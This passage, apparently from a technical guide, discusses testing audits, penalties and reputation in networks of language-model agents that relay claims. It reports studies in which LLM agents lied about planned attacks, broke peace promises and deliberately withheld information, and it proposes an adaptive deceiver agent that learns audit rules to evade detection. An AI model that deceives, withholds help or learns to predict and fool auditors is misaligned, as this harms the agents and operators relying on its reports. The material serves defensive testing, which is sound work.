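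| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation and gossip raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half of the 20 agents had instructions to put their own gain first. With GPT-4o mini, these agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time if all agents made the same number of choices.

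It is less certain that the agents cooperated because they had a reputation to lose. Agents in the full system also repeatedly read and wrote assessments of their own conduct, and the experiment had no comparison version that used neutral text of the same length. In Yang and colleagues' market, a reminder in the prompt made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty, so prompting alone might explain part of the effect here too.

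RepuNet also leaves out the problem that audits are meant to solve. Its agents see directly whether their partners cooperated, whereas the recipient of a claim usually can't see whether the sender checked it. Gossip wouldn't provide that information, because about 90% of it in RepuNet was positive. Operators who want agents to learn about faults should publish audit findings themselves.

A second experiment found that reputation can limit damage without making agents more truthful. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which 20 agents running gpt-5-mini built industry and weapons, attacked their neighbours and drew on a shared natural resource. The game lasted up to 40 turns, and everyone lost if the resource ran out. Each turn, agents announced whether they would attack next and, if so, whom.

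The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did. Without permission to lie, 44% of announcements were false, and with permission 65% were. Showing agents a summary of each neighbour's past truthfulness barely changed the overall rate. It did reduce the rarest and most harmful kind of false announcement, in which an agent promises peace and then attacks, but these made up only about 0.4 to 2% of announcements even without the summaries.

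The shared resource nevertheless lasted longer. With the truthfulness summaries, the amount left at the end rose from 40% to 54% when agents had no permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% when they did. Extinctions fell from 13% of games to zero. The number of attacks barely changed.

Some of the false announcements counted in the 44% were changes of plan rather than lies, because agents decide afresh each turn. An agent that announced an attack may find that its target has grown stronger or that another neighbour is now easier to defeat. Each agent saw its neighbours' records, but the description of the design doesn't specify whether it saw its own. If agents didn't know their own ratings, it isn't surprising that the ratings didn't make them more truthful. An operator should put each agent's own score in its prompt, along with the consequences of that score.

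More information can also make agents less careful. When Bhandary and colleagues told agents how much of a plentiful resource was left, the share remaining at the end fell from 73% to 57%. Agents might similarly check less if they learn that false claims have become rare, so a test should include a version that publishes this information.

### Unwilling or unable?

An agent that relays a false claim may have chosen not to check it, or may have tried and failed. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated these explanations in a game where agents lose nothing by helping others. Ten copies of one model each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. Their instructions were to maximize the group's total revenue. If an agent ignored a request or sent a false value, any loss fell on the recipient.

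The researchers ran eight models five times each, with 20 rounds per run. They then automated either the requests, so that agents only had to answer them, or the answers, so that agents only had to ask and submit finished tasks. The table shows how many tasks six of the models completed, as a share of what perfect cooperation achieves.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
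|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini could do the work but withheld information. The models' written reasoning often described withholding as a deliberate strategy, although this reasoning may be a justification added afterwards. General ability, measured by a public ranking of chatbots, didn't predict cooperation across the eight models.

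The result for o3-mini doesn't fit this explanation well. When nothing was automated, it answered about 95% of requests, and automating the requests cut its performance from 50% to 17%. A model that was simply unwilling to help shouldn't do so much worse when others ask more often. Each round, the automated system requested every missing piece from every agent that held it, which may have overwhelmed the model. Automating one part of an agent's job can change how it does the rest, so a test should also count how many requests agents receive.

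The deterrence condition assumes that agents skip checks to save effort. These models sometimes failed to help even when helping required no sacrifice, so making checks easier may not be enough to get agents to do them. A small bonus for truthful sharing helped models that withheld information, while explicit instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that struggled with the task. All eight models date from 2025, so an operator should repeat the diagnosis on the models it plans to use.

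### A test plan for the worked example

The best first test uses scripted agents that check claims exactly when the deterrence condition holds. This tests only the software, since the measured *R* should match the calculated value. The operator can then replace the scripts with simple agents that learn from their earnings, and finally with the language models that will run in the real network.

The table lists the conditions for each stage. All except the baseline use a 10% audit probability, because penalties and reputations have no effect unless an audit finds something. The auditor penalises missing checks and withdraws claims it finds to be false. Reputation follows the points system described earlier. Checking is worthwhile for an agent once it loses at least 11.8 per finding.

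| Condition | Loss from one finding | Predicted *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without levers | 0 | 1.50 |
| Audits only | 0 | 1.37 |
| Audits and a penalty of 8 | 8 | 1.37 |
| Audits and reputation at *λ* = 0.85 | 6.3 | 1.37 |
| Audits, a penalty of 8 and reputation at *λ* = 0.85 | 14.3 | 0.14 |
| Audits and reputation at *λ* = 0.95 | 16.8 | 0.14 |
| Audits and a penalty of 24 | 24 | 0.14 |

The combined condition is the most informative because a penalty of 8 and fast-fading reputation are each too weak to deter carelessness alone but should be enough together. Language models will probably respond more gradually than the table's predictions. If they check as often at a penalty of 8 as at 24, they are probably reacting to the mention of a penalty rather than its size. The predictions also leave out the possibility that recipients will reject claims from agents with poor scores, which would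 lower *R* further.

Detecting the difference between 1.50 and 1.37 takes about 650 relaying agents per condition, or roughly 150 planted claims if the operator counts the first three generations of each cascade. Distinguishing 1.37 from 0.14 takes fewer than ten relaying agents. The operator should still spread the claims over at least 20 runs, because agents built on one model may all change their behavior together from one run to the next.

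Three more conditions help to explain why language models respond or fail to respond:

- Replace the description of the penalty with neutral text of the same length. If checking stays just as frequent, the penalty wasn't the cause.
- Announce the audits and the penalty without carrying them out. If agents check at first and later stop, they are learning from experience.
- Run the check automatically and show the agent the result. If it still relays claims that the check refuted, the cost of checking isn't the problem.

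### Adding an adaptive deceiver

Once a setting limits the false claims that come from honest errors and carelessness, the operator should add an agent that earns 5 for each false claim it gets others to adopt. Scripted versions of this agent can copy SWARM's adaptive adversary and threshold dancer. Another scripted version should work honestly until it has a high reputation and then start lying, a strategy that He and colleagues did not test. A language model can also act as the adversary if it reads the audit rules and the records of earlier runs, and revises its plan after each run.

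A penalty of 24 is well below the roughly 59 needed to deter such lies, so the test measures how quickly audits catch this agent. They should flag it after about 11 false claims on average, and after more than 32 in only about 5% of runs. If the agent regularly makes more than 32 before being flagged, it has probably learned to predict the audits or to hide faults from the auditor.

The operator should then increase the number of deceivers, with and without a way for them to communicate. SWARM's developers report that their simulated economies started to collapse when between 37.5% and 50% of agents were adversarial. That range may not apply to a network that relays claims, but it is a reason to continue the test until about half of the agents are deceivers.

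### Signs that a setting has failed

A low average *R* isn't enough for a setting to pass. An operator should reject a setting that produces the results below, even if most false claims die out.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents check no more often at a penalty of 24 than with no penalty | They don't respond to penalties, so only interception will contain false claims |
| Agents record more checks, but false claims spread as before | Agents ignore what their checks find, or all the checks miss the same faults |
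| *R* for true claims falls toward 1 | Agents reject or withhold claims to avoid penalties |
| Careful agents lose much more than 0.12 per relayed claim at a penalty of 24 | The auditor raises false alarms more than 5% of the time |
| Average *R* is below 1, but a few runs have very large cascades | Hubs or repeated messages from several senders keep some claims alive |
| Agents stop checking when a reminder disappears from their prompts | The reminder had more effect than the penalty |

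The operator should introduce a setting that passes into the real network in stages and keep planting claims at a low rate. Those claims need the same safeguards as in the test copy, so that none of them triggers a real refund. The operator should also rerun the language-model stage whenever an owner replaces an agent's model. In Yadav and colleagues' game, o3 completed a third as many tasks as o3-mini under identical instructions, so a setting that worked could fail after a switch even between closely related models.
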